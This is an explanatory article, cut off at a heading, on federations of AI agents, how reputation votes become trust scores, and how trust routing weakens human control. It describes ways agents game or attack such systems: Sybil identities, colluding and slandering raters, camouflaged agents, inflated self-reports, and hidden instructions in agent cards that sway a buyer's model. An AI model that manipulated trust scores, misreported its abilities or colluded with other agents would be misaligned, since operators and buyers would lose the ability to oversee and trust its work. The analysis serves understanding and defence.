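# Federations of AI agents: how trust routing and reputation votes affect human control

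## What is a federation of AI agents, and what do reputation votes do in it?

A federation of AI agents is a network of agents that run on separate machines, often under separate owners, and hand tasks to one another with no central program in charge. In many federations, participants rate one another after a job, and software turns the ratings into scores that influence who gets the next job. Online marketplaces such as eBay have long used ratings this way, with people as both buyers and sellers. In a federation, an AI agent may read the score, pick the supplier and spend its owner's money before a person reviews the choice.

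### Agents, nodes and owners

*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), an analysis for the Australian government, defines an AI agent as a large language model inside software that runs it in a loop. The model plans a step, acts using whatever tools it has, observes the outcome and plans again. A chatbot that answers one question and stops is not an agent under this definition, because it can't see an attempt fail and try something else.

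A node is a single agent, or a group of agents under one owner, that can accept a task, refuse it or pass it on. Its operator is the person or organisation that runs it and can change it or switch it off. A federation is a network of nodes that share protocols (agreed formats for messages) but keep their own models, data and rules, and no node commands the rest. Competing firms have a reason to like this arrangement, because none of them has to let a rival's program direct its agents or read its files.

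Most people who have used several agents at once have used an orchestrator rather than a federation. An orchestrator is a central program or agent that assigns all the work. In commercial coding assistants, it splits a large programming job into parts and starts a sub-agent on each. The sub-agents have no tasks of their own, and whoever controls the orchestrator controls the job.

A swarm may have no orchestrator. Many agents follow simple rules or react to one another's output, and their interactions produce the overall behaviour. That behaviour can be as hard to predict as a federation's, but one owner runs every agent in the swarm and can read all the logs, rewrite all the instructions and turn off all the machines. Federations of agents also differ from federated learning, in which nodes train a model together while keeping their data local. Nodes in a federation of agents keep separate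 models and exchange tasks and results.

Some federations have shared rules. Sellers on an online marketplace, for instance, all accept its terms, and the marketplace can suspend a seller whose agent breaks them. Reid and colleagues use the phrase "federated governance" only for networks like this. They treat open environments, such as the public internet, as a separate category in which an agent meets counterparties that nobody has vetted. Both fit the definition of a federation, but in an open environment an injured party may have nobody to complain to.

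### One code audit, from search to rating

Suppose a payments company has written new software and wants an outsider to check it for security holes before release. The company gives its node a budget and a deadline, and has no auditor in mind.

The node relies on two protocols. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic introduced in late 2024, standardises how an agent connects to tools and data. The company's agent uses it to open the code repository and run the existing tests. The Agent2Agent protocol (A2A), which Google published in April 2025 and later gave to the Linux Foundation, standardises how one agent delegates work to another. According to Ghumare's developer guide *A2A v1.0* (2026), an agent that uses A2A publishes an "agent card" at a fixed address on its website. The card is a short structured file that states who the agent is, what it can do, where to reach it and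 how to log in.

A fixed address helps only a node that already knows which website to visit. A2A has no standard registry, so the company's node has to consult a catalogue somebody has built, and whoever maintains it already has some influence over which auditors the node considers. Suppose the catalogue returns three auditors, Alder, Birch and Cedar.

Their cards all advertise security audits, but the term has no fixed meaning in A2A, which describes a skill with a name, some tags and a few example requests. Alder might mean a line-by-line review and Birch an automatic scan that takes four minutes. The company's agent has to guess from the wording. It also has to guess whether the wording is true, since agent cards are "fundamentally self-claims" (*Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto*, 2026).

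Operators can now sign their cards cryptographically, which stops one kind of fraud. An attacker who copies Alder's card and changes only the web address, to divert the work, cannot reproduce Alder's signature. But a dishonest auditor can sign its own card as correctly as an honest one. Ghumare notes that checking the signature shows that the card is intact, and that whether to give work to the organisation behind the key is a separate decision. The buyer's language model also reads the card as part of its prompt, so a card can carry hidden instructions meant to sway the model's choice.

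The company's node can now reach three auditors but has no basis for choosing between them. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (Xiong, Li and colleagues, 2026) says that MCP and A2A "address communication, but not trust". Reputation is one way to establish that trust.

A reputation vote is a rating that one node, or its owner, gives another node based on a real or claimed dealing with it. A trust score is a number that software computes from votes and other records to predict how a node will behave. Trust routing means using trust scores or chains of trust to choose which node receives a task, a payment or a permission. A chain of trust might run from the company to a firm it knows, and from that firm to an auditor.

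In the example, Alder has four votes that average 98 out of 100, Birch has three hundred that average 91, and Cedar has none. It is not obvious which should get the job, because four votes are little evidence and Birch's three hundred could all be for small jobs unlike this one. Cedar may be the best auditor, but if every buyer requires a track record, it can never build one. *Crypto x AI* notes this tendency to favour incumbents.

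The company's node picks Birch and sends it the request in a message. Birch's node opens a task with an ID and a state, such as submitted, working, completed or failed, that changes as the work proceeds. The state is nearly all the company can see. A2A is designed for opaque agents, so it does not expose Birch's model, tools, memory or plan. If Birch passes half the code to a fourth node, the company may never find out. When the work is finished, Birch's node returns an "artifact", A2A's term for a task's output, which here is a report listing eleven flaws.

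Payment runs over a separate protocol. A common one, x402, lets a program pay for a service inside an ordinary web request, typically with a digital token pegged to the dollar. The company's node pays and then leaves a vote, for example 95 out of 100 with the tag "security audit". The node may submit the vote to the marketplace or to a public record such as the ERC-8004 registries, which keep agents' identities and ratings on blockchains.

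That 95 reflects what the company could observe. The report came on time, it read well, and the eleven flaws were real. The company does not know whether Birch missed a twelfth flaw or kept a copy of the code. *Crypto x AI* similarly notes that leaks of private data are hard to trace to the agent responsible, so reputation reacts to them slowly. To get better evidence, the company would need verification, a check of the work that doesn't rely on another node's opinion. For example, it could plant a known flaw in the code and see whether Birch found it. Verification takes effort on every job and a rating takes almost none, which largely explains why ratings are popular.

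A node can also vote when no job has taken place. Cedar's operator could register fifty new nodes and have each of them praise Cedar's work. These would be Sybil identities, false identities that one party uses to pose as many. The fraud lies in presenting one party's opinion as the opinion of fifty, so owning many agents is not in itself a Sybil attack. Reid and colleagues report that security researchers could find only about 17,000 human owners behind more than 1.5 million agents on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, but some of those owners may just have been enthusiasts. An operator can also abandon a node with a bad record and return under a new name.

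### Control without a coordinator

Control over an AI system means that the people responsible for it can see what it does, direct it, stop it and establish who is accountable for it. A company that runs an orchestrator can, at least in principle, do all four from one place. In a federation, each of the four is difficult for a different reason.

The payments company can log only what its own node sends and receives. Birch's operator keeps separate logs, in a different format and behind a different login. Even if both sets are perfect, some harms are visible only across the whole network. Reid and colleagues give the example of sales agents on a marketplace that each learn independently that rivals match price cuts and often follow price rises, so prices drift up. No seller told its agent to collude, and each seller who inspects its own agent finds a series of sensible decisions. Somebody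 has to watch all the sellers at once, but a federation has no one in that role unless its members create it.

An operator can direct its own node but can only make requests of other nodes. Even an order to its own node may not take effect in time. Reid and colleagues describe a hypothetical company that authorises its purchasing agent to spend up to $20,000, notices that it meant $10,000, and lowers the limit while the agent is still negotiating. The agent checked its authority only once, at the start, so it closes the deal above the new limit. The same software fault could occur inside a single firm, where somebody would cancel the transaction. In the federation, another company holds a commitment and may already have shipped the goods, so the buyer has to go through the marketplace's dispute process.

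Trust routing makes it even harder for people to direct the work, because when votes shift, work moves from one node to another without anyone ordering the change. The company chose to rely on scores, but Birch got the work because of strangers' votes.

People could keep more control over such decisions if the protocols required agents to refer some of them to a human. *Governance Gaps in Agent Interoperability Protocols* (Kang and Diponegoro, 2026) compared five protocols, including MCP and A2A, and found that none had a mechanism for escalating a group's decisions to human authority. A2A does let an agent pause a task until a credential or a person's approval arrives, as Ghumare describes, but it has no rule about which decisions need that approval. Each operator therefore decides for its own node, and a careful operator may well be dealing with a careless one.

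The company can switch off its own node in seconds. It can also ask Birch to cancel the task, but Birch's software and any subcontractor Birch has brought in then have to carry out the request. A fault is harder to stop when it spreads through something many nodes share, such as a registry or a popular tool. Stock exchanges have circuit breakers that suspend trading when prices fall too fast. Reid and colleagues find no equivalent that works across agent platforms, and add that an operator who triggered a general halt might have no legal protection against claims from everyone whose business it interrupted.

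*Establishing who is responsible.* Suppose thieves exploit the flaw that Birch missed, which was in code that had gone to Birch's subcontractor. To discover this, an investigator has to combine the records of three organisations. Reid and colleagues point out that this is possible only if the participants share a system of identities and each signs the record of what its agents did. A node's name or payment address is not much use alone. *Agent-to-Agent Finance* (2026) argues that an agent's identity should link its operator, its software version, the tasks it may perform and the payments it may authorise, along with evidence of its past behaviour. Even then, the investigator would still have to work out what, if anything, the three hundred voters who recommended Birch are responsible for.

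### How much of this exists in 2026

Support for the protocols has grown quickly. The Linux Foundation's *A2A Protocol Surpasses 150 Organizations, Lands in Major Cloud Platforms* (2026) reported that more than 150 organisations supported A2A in April, up from just over 50 a year earlier. The figure was still "over 150" in August, when the project moved to the Agentic AI Foundation (AAIF), which is also part of the Linux Foundation. The AAIF's announcement, *A2A joins AAIF's open agentic stack* (2026), lists some live uses. For example, Huawei has made A2A the standard link between its phone assistant, Celia, and the agents inside other companies' apps.

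But a list of supporters is weak evidence of how much work agents pass to each other. Reid and colleagues consulted a selection of companies around the middle of the year and found that many had several agents but seldom connected them on purpose. The customer-facing agents they found mostly had narrow tasks and tight limits.

Payments are better evidence of activity. *AgentValve* (Zhang, Luo and Kate, 2026), a proposal for limiting losses to fake identities, cites over 160 million x402 payments in the year before June 2026. *The Web4 Agent Economy* (Jin, Wu and colleagues, 2026) counted 11.64 million x402 payments on a single blockchain in 30 days, worth $639,049, or about five and a half cents each. At that price the typical purchase is probably a single request for data or computing, and an audit of a payment system would be a very unusual one.

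Jin and colleagues also counted 386,665 agent identities in the ERC-8004 registries on 3 August 2026, and Zhang and colleagues cite a figure of more than 550,000 for blockchain-based markets by October. An identity can be registered without a working agent behind it. On the three blockchains that Xiong and colleagues examined up to 13 May, only 3%, 4% and 15% of identities had both a valid description file and a service that responded.

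## How are votes turned into a trust score?

Software computes trust scores by applying a formula to the votes, and the choice of formula can decide who gets the work. In the code audit, Alder has four votes and Birch has three hundred. On a scale from 0 to 1, a plain mean gives Alder 0.98 and Birch 0.91. Another common formula, applied to the same votes, gives Alder 0.82 and Birch 0.91, which puts Birch ahead.

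In their survey of trust and reputation systems for online services, Jøsang, Ismail and Boyd note that scores help people decide whom to deal with and give everyone a reason to behave well. These aims can conflict, because counting old votes helps predict how a steady node will behave but also lets a node keep a good score after its behavior gets worse.

### The plain mean

The mean is the sum of the votes divided by their number. Anyone can check it by hand, and an operator who disputes a score can see which votes produced it.

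The mean's main weakness is that it doesn't account for the number of votes. A new vote v changes a mean of n votes by (v − mean)/(n + 1), so a single zero lowers Alder's score from 0.98 to 0.78 but Birch's only from 0.910 to 0.907, because Alder has far fewer votes. A newcomer with one perfect vote outranks them both, and a perfect vote can be easy to arrange.

The same arithmetic makes an established node's score slow to fall, because the mean gives a vote from two years ago the same weight as one from this morning. If Birch's owner swapped in a much worse model and the next ten audits all scored zero, Birch's mean would still be 0.88.

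A running total of good ratings minus bad ones is simpler still. *Manipulation-resistant reputation for peer-to-peer scientific publishing* (2026) gives eBay's feedback forum as an example. This method favors sellers with many ratings, so one with 300 good ratings and 30 bad ones scores 270, while one with 100 good ratings and no bad ones scores 100.

Neither formula can make up for uninformative votes. *Distributed Reputation Management for Electronic Commerce* cites research that found eBay ratings were almost always positive, and that buyers' ratings of sellers closely tracked sellers' ratings of buyers. People seem to have returned favours and punished complaints. If nearly every vote is near the maximum, differences between averages are weak evidence of quality.

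### The moving average

A moving average gives recent results more weight. Qi, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Transparent and Incentive-Compatible Collaboration in Decentralized LLM Multi-Agent Systems*, use one in a framework where programs on a blockchain register agents, assign tasks and update reputations. The rule is:

new score = λ × old score + (1 − λ) × latest result

The constant λ, between 0 and 1, sets how much of the old score is kept at each update. In this framework, the latest result combines the quality of the work with its punctuality. The software stores only one number per node, which is convenient on a blockchain, where storage costs money.

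Suppose λ is 0.9 and a node with a score of 0.95 starts failing every job completely. Each failure removes a tenth of the score, which falls to 0.855, 0.770, 0.693, 0.623, 0.561, 0.505 and 0.454. A buyer that accepts any node above 0.5 would keep hiring this node until its seventh failure. With λ at 0.5, one failure would be enough to rule the node out, but one unlucky job or malicious vote would do the same damage to a good node.

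The score also doesn't show how much evidence it is based on. If newcomers start at 0.5 and λ is 0.9, a score of 0.67 could belong to a newcomer with four perfect jobs or to a long-serving node that fails a third of its jobs. Because the score changes only when a result arrives, a node that has been idle for a year keeps its old score, even if its owner has since replaced the model.

Qi and colleagues tested their framework with 20 simulated agents over 50 rounds. The task success rate rose from about 80% to 94%, but reputation probably contributed little to the increase. All the agents' reputation scores started at 0.5 and ended between 0.43 and 0.56, too close together to distinguish good agents from bad. An agent's chance of success in the simulation depended on its workload and how well its skills matched the task, so there were no secretly poor or dishonest agents to detect. Qi and colleagues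 acknowledge that the framework assumes cooperative agents.

The final scores are also hard to reconcile with the formula. Task quality averaged 0.82, which should have pulled the scores up. Qi and colleagues suggest that the agents behaved alike and shared the work evenly, which would explain why the scores were close together but not why they stayed near 0.5. A λ very close to 1 would keep them near their starting point, but the paper doesn't give λ's value, and a high λ wouldn't explain why the mean score fell slightly, to 0.488, instead of rising.

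### The beta model

The beta model treats a trust score as an estimate of how often a node succeeds, and makes the estimate cautious when evidence is thin. Jøsang and Ismail (2002), in *The Beta Reputation System*, proposed it for online commerce. If a node has r good results and s bad ones, its score is:

(r + 1) / (r + s + 2)

A node with 8 good results and 2 bad ones scores (8 + 1)/(10 + 2), or 0.75, while the plain mean is 0.80. The added 1 and 2 give every node one imaginary success and one imaginary failure at the start. This is an even prior, which treats every success rate from 0 to 1 as equally likely before any votes arrive. The imaginary results matter less as real votes accumulate, so a node with 80 good results and 20 bad ones scores 0.79.

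The score is the average of a beta distribution, a curve that shows how plausible each possible success rate is, given the votes. The curve's width, measured by its standard deviation, shows how uncertain the score is. The standard deviation is 0.12 after ten results, 8 of them good, and 0.04 after a hundred results in the same proportion. A buyer who sees both the score and the standard deviation can tell a promising newcomer from a proven supplier, which neither the mean nor the moving average allows.

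Jøsang and Ismail let r and s take fractional values, so a half-satisfied buyer can add 0.5 to each. Alder's four votes then count as 3.92 good results and 0.08 bad ones, which gives a score of 0.82. Birch scores 0.91, and Cedar, which has no votes, scores 0.50.

They also added a forgetting factor, which multiplies the old r and s by a constant each time a new vote arrives. A node's old failures therefore count for less over time, but there is never enough evidence to justify high confidence in any node, which limits how high a score can go. With a factor of 0.9, the remembered good results can never add up to more than 10, so even a node that has never failed cannot score above 11/12, or about 0.92.

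The last addition reduces the weight of votes from raters with weak records. One good vote from a rater with three good results and no bad ones counts as half a vote. If that rater also has three bad results, the vote counts as 0.29 of a vote. A rater with no record has no influence. The calculation assumes that reports are independent and that no participant can change identity, and an open federation easily breaks both assumptions.

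### Cairn: a beta score that expires

*Reputation as Community Memory for the Agentic Web* (Chard, Ellerm and colleagues, 2026) adapts the beta model for AI agents. The paper's service, Cairn, lets an agent look up a tool, a data source or another agent before using it and rate it afterwards. A small language model can write each rating automatically.

Cairn makes votes expire with time. Their weight halves every three days, so an idle node's score drifts back towards 0.5. Cairn then pulls the result further towards 0.5 if there are few votes, a step called shrinkage:

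confidence c = n / (n + 3)

published score = c × beta score + (1 − c) × 0.5

Here n is the number of votes after decay. A single vote of zero against a new node gives a beta score of 1/3 and a confidence of 1/4, so the published score is 0.458. One hostile or mistaken rater therefore has very little effect on the score. The node with 8 good results and 2 bad ones scores 0.69 if all ten votes are fresh, 0.63 after three idle days, and 0.51 after two idle weeks.

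The moving average, one of the four rules, starts each of the three auditors at a trust score of 0.5, with λ set to 0.9. The calculation assumes that each auditor's votes are all close to that auditor's average.

| Rule | Alder (4 votes) | Birch (300 votes) | Cedar (no votes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain mean | 0.98 | 0.91 | none |
| Moving average | 0.67 | 0.91 | 0.50 |
| Beta model | 0.82 | 0.91 | 0.50 |
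| Cairn, all votes cast today | 0.68 | 0.90 | 0.50 |
| Cairn, Birch's votes cast one a day | 0.68 | 0.68 | 0.50 |

In the last row, decay reduces Birch's votes to the equivalent of fewer than five, so nearly a year of steady work earns it the same score that Alder gets from four fresh votes. A three-day half-life may suit a web service that thousands of agents call every hour, but it discards most of the useful evidence about auditors, who might finish one job a week. Cairn also doesn't recommend entities with a confidence below 0.3, and a node with ten fresh ratings would fall below that threshold after about nine idle days.

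*Deliberative Curation* (Johnson, 2026) describes a system where agents vote on what to admit to a shared knowledge base, and where votes decay differently. The system shrinks both beta parameters by the same proportion, including the imaginary votes. The idle node's score therefore stays at 0.75, but new votes move it more easily. This avoids penalising a node for being idle, but a buyer who looks only at the score can't tell that the evidence is stale.

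Chard and colleagues simulated agents that misbehaved in several ways. They used slightly stronger shrinkage and averaged the results over 100 runs. The scores were accurate when raters were honest. For agents that answered correctly only part of the time, the final score differed from the true success rate by 0.017 on average.

The "liars" in the simulation always gave wrong answers but rated others truthfully. How well Cairn detected them depended on how agents chose whom to ask. Chard and colleagues measured detection with F1, which reaches 1 only if the system flags every liar and nobody else. F1 was 1.00 when agents chose at random and 0.94 when they chose in proportion to scores. It fell to 0.07 when agents dealt only with nodes above a minimum score and confidence, because the liars received no requests and so nobody gathered evidence against them. Such a filter keeps work away from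 liars, but it also shuts out Cedar, because a node with no ratings has a confidence of zero.

Some simulated agents camouflaged themselves by answering correctly for a while before switching to always answering wrongly. Cairn caught 95% of them within the simulated period and the rest in longer runs. A caught agent received little work, but as the votes against it expired, other agents tried it again. It then gave more wrong answers before Cairn flagged it again.

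Collusion caused a sharper failure. The simulated colluders gave one another top marks and everyone else zero. With random choice, Cairn detected them while they were a minority, but detection collapsed once they no longer were. Slanderers, who rated every peer zero, caused almost no false accusations while they were few, but as they approached half the population, Cairn flagged nearly all the honest agents.

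The cliff results from how Cairn's formula weights votes. A rater can mark its own vote as weaker evidence, for instance if it inspected a tool without using it, but the rater's reputation does not affect the vote's weight. Whoever casts most of the votes therefore controls the scores.

A field test suggests that what people vote on matters as much as the formula. Chard and colleagues had a language model rate three comments by each of 5,000 agents on Moltbook, the social network for AI agents. The ratings had almost no correlation with the agents' karma, the site's measure of standing (r = 0.02). Median karma was 117 in the low-quality group and 116 in the high-quality group. The ratings are an imperfect measure of quality, though a second model's ratings were similar (r = 0.85). Still, karma on Moltbook appears to measure popularity, and no averaging rule would turn it into evidence of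 good work.

### EigenTrust: weighting each vote by the voter's own trust

If a majority of voters may be dishonest, one remedy is to give more weight to votes from trusted voters. *The EigenTrust Algorithm for Reputation Management in P2P Networks* (Kamvar, Schlosser and Garcia-Molina, 2003) shows how to compute trust scores this way, even though the trust in those voters also has to come from votes. The algorithm was designed for file-sharing networks, where some participants answered every search with fake files.

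Each node first takes its satisfactory dealings with every other node and subtracts the unsatisfactory ones. It replaces negative results with zero and divides by the total, so the trust it gives out adds up to 1. Without this division, a node could give a friend a million points. If cᵢⱼ is the share of node i's trust that goes to node j, the software computes new scores from old ones:

new score of j = the sum, over all nodes i, of cᵢⱼ × old score of i

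The software repeats this step until the scores stop changing. In linear algebra terms, the final list of scores is the principal eigenvector of the table of shares, which gives the method its name. A node's score equals the fraction of time a visitor would spend there while wandering through the network, moving from node i to node j with probability cᵢⱼ.

In an example federation of five nodes, A splits its trust equally between B and C, and B splits its trust equally between A and C. C gives 0.8 of its trust to A and 0.2 to D. D and E trust only each other. Their votes would look the same whether they were two fake identities with one owner or two honest specialists who work only together.

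Every node starts with a trust score of 0.2. In each round C sends a fifth of its trust to D, and none comes back because D and E pass whatever they receive to each other. A, B and C together hold 0.60 at the start, 0.56 after one round and 0.52 after two. They keep losing about 7% per round, so after fifty rounds they hold less than 0.02 in total. D and E end up with all the trust in the network, although their only outside endorsement was a weak one from C.

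Kamvar and colleagues dealt with such traps by adding what they call pre-trusted peers. These are trust roots, nodes that the designers decide to trust from the start and from which the software derives trust in the others. In each round, a fixed share a of all trust returns to the roots, and the votes distribute the rest:

new score of j = (1 − a) × trust that j receives through votes + a × j's share as a root

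Suppose A is the only root and a is 0.2. The scores settle at 0.415 for A, 0.166 for B, 0.233 for C, 0.103 for D and 0.083 for E. B's score is half of A's 0.415, multiplied by 0.8. D and E still have 0.186 between them, but this would fall to zero if C withdrew its endorsement.

### What the choice of trust root decides

The votes stay the same in every column of the next table. Only the root changes, with a at 0.2 wherever there is one.

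| Node | No root | Root is A | Root is D | All five share the root |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0.415 | 0 | 0.191 |
| B | 0 | 0.166 | 0 | 0.116 |
| C | 0 | 0.233 | 0 | 0.163 |
| D and E together | 1 | 0.186 | 1 | 0.530 |

When D is the root, A, B and C score zero however good their work is, because no chain of trust leads from D to them. The root therefore determines whose opinions count first and which parts of the network can earn any trust. Sharing the root among all five nodes gives D and E more than half the trust, even though it looks neutral. Anyone who can register more identities also gets a larger share of such a root.

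Increasing a gives more protection against closed groups but makes everyone more dependent on the root's opinions. If A is the root and a rises to 0.5, the combined score of D and E falls to 0.04, while A's score rises to 0.62.

The choice is a matter of governance as well as mathematics, because somebody has to name the roots. Kamvar and colleagues suggested naming very few, such as the network's designers, and warned that a root belonging to a malicious group would compromise the scores. They left the method of choosing roots to later research. They also noted that roots can be kept anonymous to make them harder to attack. In a federation of agents that do paid work, anonymity would also prevent an operator with a poor score from finding out whose opinions the calculation started from.

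*EigenBench* (2025) uses EigenTrust to rank AI models by how they judge one another's behaviour, but it has no trusted root. All models start with equal scores, and the scores converge because the formula gives every model at least a little trust in every other model, which prevents any pair from trapping all the trust. A group of models that favoured one another would still raise their own scores.

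Kamvar and colleagues tested EigenTrust in simulations with three pre-trusted peers. When 40% of the peers were malicious and endorsed one another, about 87% of downloads were fake if peers chose sources at random, and about 10% if they used EigenTrust. Some of the remaining fakes came from honest peers, who made mistakes 5% of the time. EigenTrust still worked well when 70% of the peers were malicious, well above the share at which Cairn's equal weighting fails. But the simulation assumed that the network computed the scores correctly. In the proposed system, several peers compute each score and settle differences by majority vote, and a malicious group with more than 40% of the network could corrupt that process.

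Attackers did better when they served some genuine files. In a network where malicious peers did so half the time, 28% of downloads were fake. In another simulation, some attackers served only genuine files, earned trust and passed it to accomplices who served fakes. Working this way, attackers needed about 400 genuine uploads to get 5,000 fake files downloaded, compared with more than 1,000 when each attacker served both real and fake files. Kamvar and colleagues acknowledged that EigenTrust does not address a peer that plants a virus in every hundredth file. An auditor that did ninety-nine honest jobs and sold the hundredth client's code would be a similar case.

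*Enforcing Trust Accountability with Backward Propagation* (2026) notes that peers who give misleading endorsements may face no significant consequences. In the five-node network, C's mistaken endorsement of D reduces the scores of A, B and C by 19% each, so C's score does not fall relative to A's or B's.

A beta score of 0.75 means that a node is expected to succeed three times out of four, whereas A's EigenTrust score of 0.415 is its share of all the trust in the network. If a thousand nodes joined, A's score would shrink even if its work stayed the same. Kamvar and colleagues note that two nodes with equal values might both be excellent or both mediocre. Because the software replaces negative results with zero, a node that has cheated B looks the same in B's votes as one B has never met.

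Johnson sets each agent's voting power using a weighted average of its beta and EigenTrust scores. In a simulation with 100 agents, 82.6% of the contributions the full system accepted deserved acceptance, compared with 79.1% under simple majority voting. With more bad agents, the figures were 80.7% and 74.0%. Weighting votes by reputation accounted for 3.2 percentage points with fewer bad agents and 6.9 with more. Hiding votes until every agent had committed to one accounted for more, at over 8 points.

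The beta part probably contributed most of the trust score, unless the software rescales the numbers, because beta scores lie between 0 and 1 while EigenTrust scores for 100 agents average only 0.01. Johnson's beta scores also rest on questionable evidence, since an agent's score rises when its vote matches the final decision. An agent that correctly opposes the majority therefore loses influence over the next vote.

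### One score for everyone or a different score for each node

EigenTrust produces a global score, so every node that looks up A sees 0.415. A personal score depends on which node is asking. Zacharia and Maes (2000) developed an early system of each kind in *Trust Management Through Reputation Mechanisms*. *Manipulation-resistant reputation for peer-to-peer scientific publishing* describes both systems. Sporas gives each user one score and starts newcomers at the minimum, so nobody gains by abandoning a bad record. Histos calculates a separate score for each enquirer, using the ratings that connect the enquirer to the node being scored.

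A global score is useful to a node with no experience. The payments company had never hired an auditor, so a personal score based only on its own dealings would have been 0.5 for all three. A global score is also easier to inspect and appeal against, because there is only one. But an error in it harms a node everywhere, and an attacker who inflates it deceives every buyer at once. A single number also doesn't show which kind of work earned it, so *TrustFlow* (2026) keeps separate scores by field.

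Global scores can also miss selective cheating. A node might serve everyone well except one competitor. Kamvar and colleagues suggest that each node blend the global score with its own experience:

personal score = d × global score + (1 − d) × own trust

When d is 0.5, C's personal score for D is 0.15. A's is 0.05 because A has had no good experience with D. If D later cheats C, C can cut its own part of the score to zero without persuading anyone else.

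Some recent systems for language-model agents use only personal scores. In *Knowing Whom to Trust is not Enough* (2026), each negotiating agent keeps private beta scores for the others. The language model only counts good and bad conduct in the public transcript, and ordinary code computes the score from those counts, so the model cannot adjust the score to fit its impression of another agent.

*Towards Adaptive, Scalable, and Robust Coordination of LLM Agents* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) also lets agents consult witnesses. Each agent keeps one beta rating for how well a peer works and another for how reliably that peer reports on others. The agent compares a witness's report with its own current belief and marks the witness down if the two differ too much. Accepted reports count for less than direct experience. This makes slander harder, but it can also penalise an honest witness who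 is the first to notice that a good peer has turned bad.

Li and colleagues tested the design on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects. A group of two truthful agents and three that tried to mislead them answered 83.0% of questions correctly, compared with 33.3% without the reputation system. Although outnumbered, the truthful agents did not need a trust root because each could check the answers itself.

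That ability limits how far the result carries over to a real federation. Every agent, including the "watchdog" that checked the answers, used the same language model, which scored 81.7% on its own. With three saboteurs in the group, reputation therefore restored accuracy to roughly that of one agent working alone. The payments company hired an auditor because it could not do the audit itself, so it cannot easily judge the auditor's work either.

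## How does a federation route tasks by trust, and does it work better?

To route a task, software can divide it into parts, match each part with nodes that could do it, choose among those nodes, and merge the results. Trust scores mostly affect the choice among nodes that all look suitable. In tests that measure their effect separately, trust scores add about one percentage point of accuracy when every node is honest, and nearly fifty points in one experiment where three of the five nodes lied. Several of the systems, including one with "federation" in its name, still rely on an orchestrator.

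### Matching on advertised ability

The simplest routers ignore ratings and rely on nodes' descriptions of themselves. *Federation of Agents* (Giusti, Werner and colleagues, 2025) describes one such system from CERN, the European particle physics laboratory. Each node publishes a profile listing its abilities, the computing resources it needs, its permissions and the rules it follows. A language model turns the description of abilities into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. A search for "interpret a blood test" can therefore find a node whose profile mentions laboratory medicine, even though the words differ.

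An orchestrator runs the whole process. It asks up to four suitable nodes how they would split the task and merges their proposals into a chart of subtasks, which shows what has to finish before something else can start. It then scores every pairing of a subtask with a node:

score = similarity of abilities × permission (1 or 0) × resource fit × similarity of rules

Because the terms are multiplied together, a node without the necessary permission scores zero, however capable it is. Several nodes may receive the same subtask. They write drafts, criticise one another's work for up to three rounds and vote on when to stop. The orchestrator then combines the agreed answers in the order the chart requires.

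The system does not verify the abilities that nodes advertise. Giusti and colleagues list false claims of ability and coordinated groups of fake identities as open problems. The orchestrator updates each node's reputation after a task, but the experiment doesn't measure whether this helps.

That experiment used HealthBench Hard, a set of 1,000 difficult medical conversations with marking criteria written by physicians. Another language model marked the answers. Four nodes running small language models on one workstation scored 0.13 out of 1, compared with about 0.01 for the best single model and about 0.02 for an uncoordinated ensemble of the four models. The gain over the best single model was about 0.12, from a baseline close to the minimum score, which Giusti and colleagues describe as a thirteenfold improvement.

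The system also did far more work per question than the single model. Its settings allowed four subtasks, four nodes on each, and a draft plus three revisions from every node, so it could produce up to 64 pieces of writing where the single model produced one. An average question took nine minutes. But Giusti and colleagues found that assigning subtasks at random gave markedly worse results, which is better evidence that the matching itself helped.

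Routing tasks by nodes' unchecked claims about their own quality can be worse than routing at random. Prakash (2026), in *The Provenance Paradox in Multi-Agent LLM Routing*, simulated ten nodes, three of which overstated their quality by about 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1. A router that always chose the highest claim sent every task to those three, and the average quality of the work was 0.55, compared with 0.68 for random choice. Prakash then varied the number of dishonest nodes, the size of their exaggerations and the size of the pool, and found that trusting the claims was worse than random choice in 10 of 36 combinations. This happened only when a fairly large share of the nodes were dishonest and their exaggerations were fairly large.

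Prakash's remedy is to label each claim with its origin, such as the node itself, a record of past jobs or an outside benchmark, so that a router can ignore what nodes claim about themselves. In the simulation, routing on verified quality gave 0.95, but the router was given each node's true quality. In a small test of ten tasks with three versions of Anthropic's Claude models, routing on verified scores gave an average mark of 9.30 out of 10, which was better than the 8.90 from believing the nodes' claims but no better than choosing at random.

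### Passing tasks between neighbours

A task can find a suitable node without an orchestrator if each node decides only whether to do the task or pass it on. Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *DEALS*, give every node a queue and a fixed set of neighbours. Each neighbour reports its backlog, which is the number of tasks of a given type that it has waiting or under way, and its success rate on that type. The node then works out a forwarding score for each neighbour:

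score = own backlog − neighbour's backlog + V × (neighbour's success rate − own success rate)

The constant V sets how much weight success rate gets relative to queue length. Suppose a node has five tasks and a success rate of 0.70. One neighbour has three tasks and a rate of 0.60, and another has seven tasks and a rate of 0.90. If V is 0, they score 2 and −2, so the less busy neighbour is better. If V is 20, they score 0 and 2, so the more reliable neighbour is better. The node forwards the task only if the best score exceeds a set margin, and otherwise keeps it.

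A node that keeps a task can finish it, or solve part of it and put the rest back in its own queue. It may then forward the rest to another node, so the task is split up along the way, without an overall plan. Limits on forwarding and splitting keep a task from circulating indefinitely.

Huang and colleagues report that their federation had the highest average accuracy of the methods they compared and 4.7 to 22.7 times the throughput. The speed probably comes more from nodes working on several tasks at once than from routing by success rate. Using success rates did improve accuracy compared with routing on backlog alone. The rates came from a practice phase in which software checked each answer. The system froze them before the test began, so a node that later got worse would have kept its old rate.

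Each node also tracks and reports its own success rate and backlog. This is harmless when one team runs all the nodes, but if nodes have separate owners, an owner could attract more paid work by overstating its node's success rate and understating its backlog.

Li and colleagues also do without an orchestrator. Their agents keep private ratings of their peers and of the witnesses who report on those peers. Each agent posts a description of the messages it can handle. When an agent finishes a step, its software compares the output with the posted descriptions, selects the one to three closest matches, and drops any agent it has rated unreliable. For example, a mathematician agent might send a half-finished calculation to a programmer agent. The recipient rewrites its description to suit what it has received, does its part and passes the result on. After at most five rounds, one agent gives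 the final answer.

Li and colleagues tested five nodes, all running the same commercial model, on five benchmarks of general knowledge, mathematics and programming. The average score was 90.0%, compared with 88.0% for the best rival method.

### Weighing reputation against skill and workload

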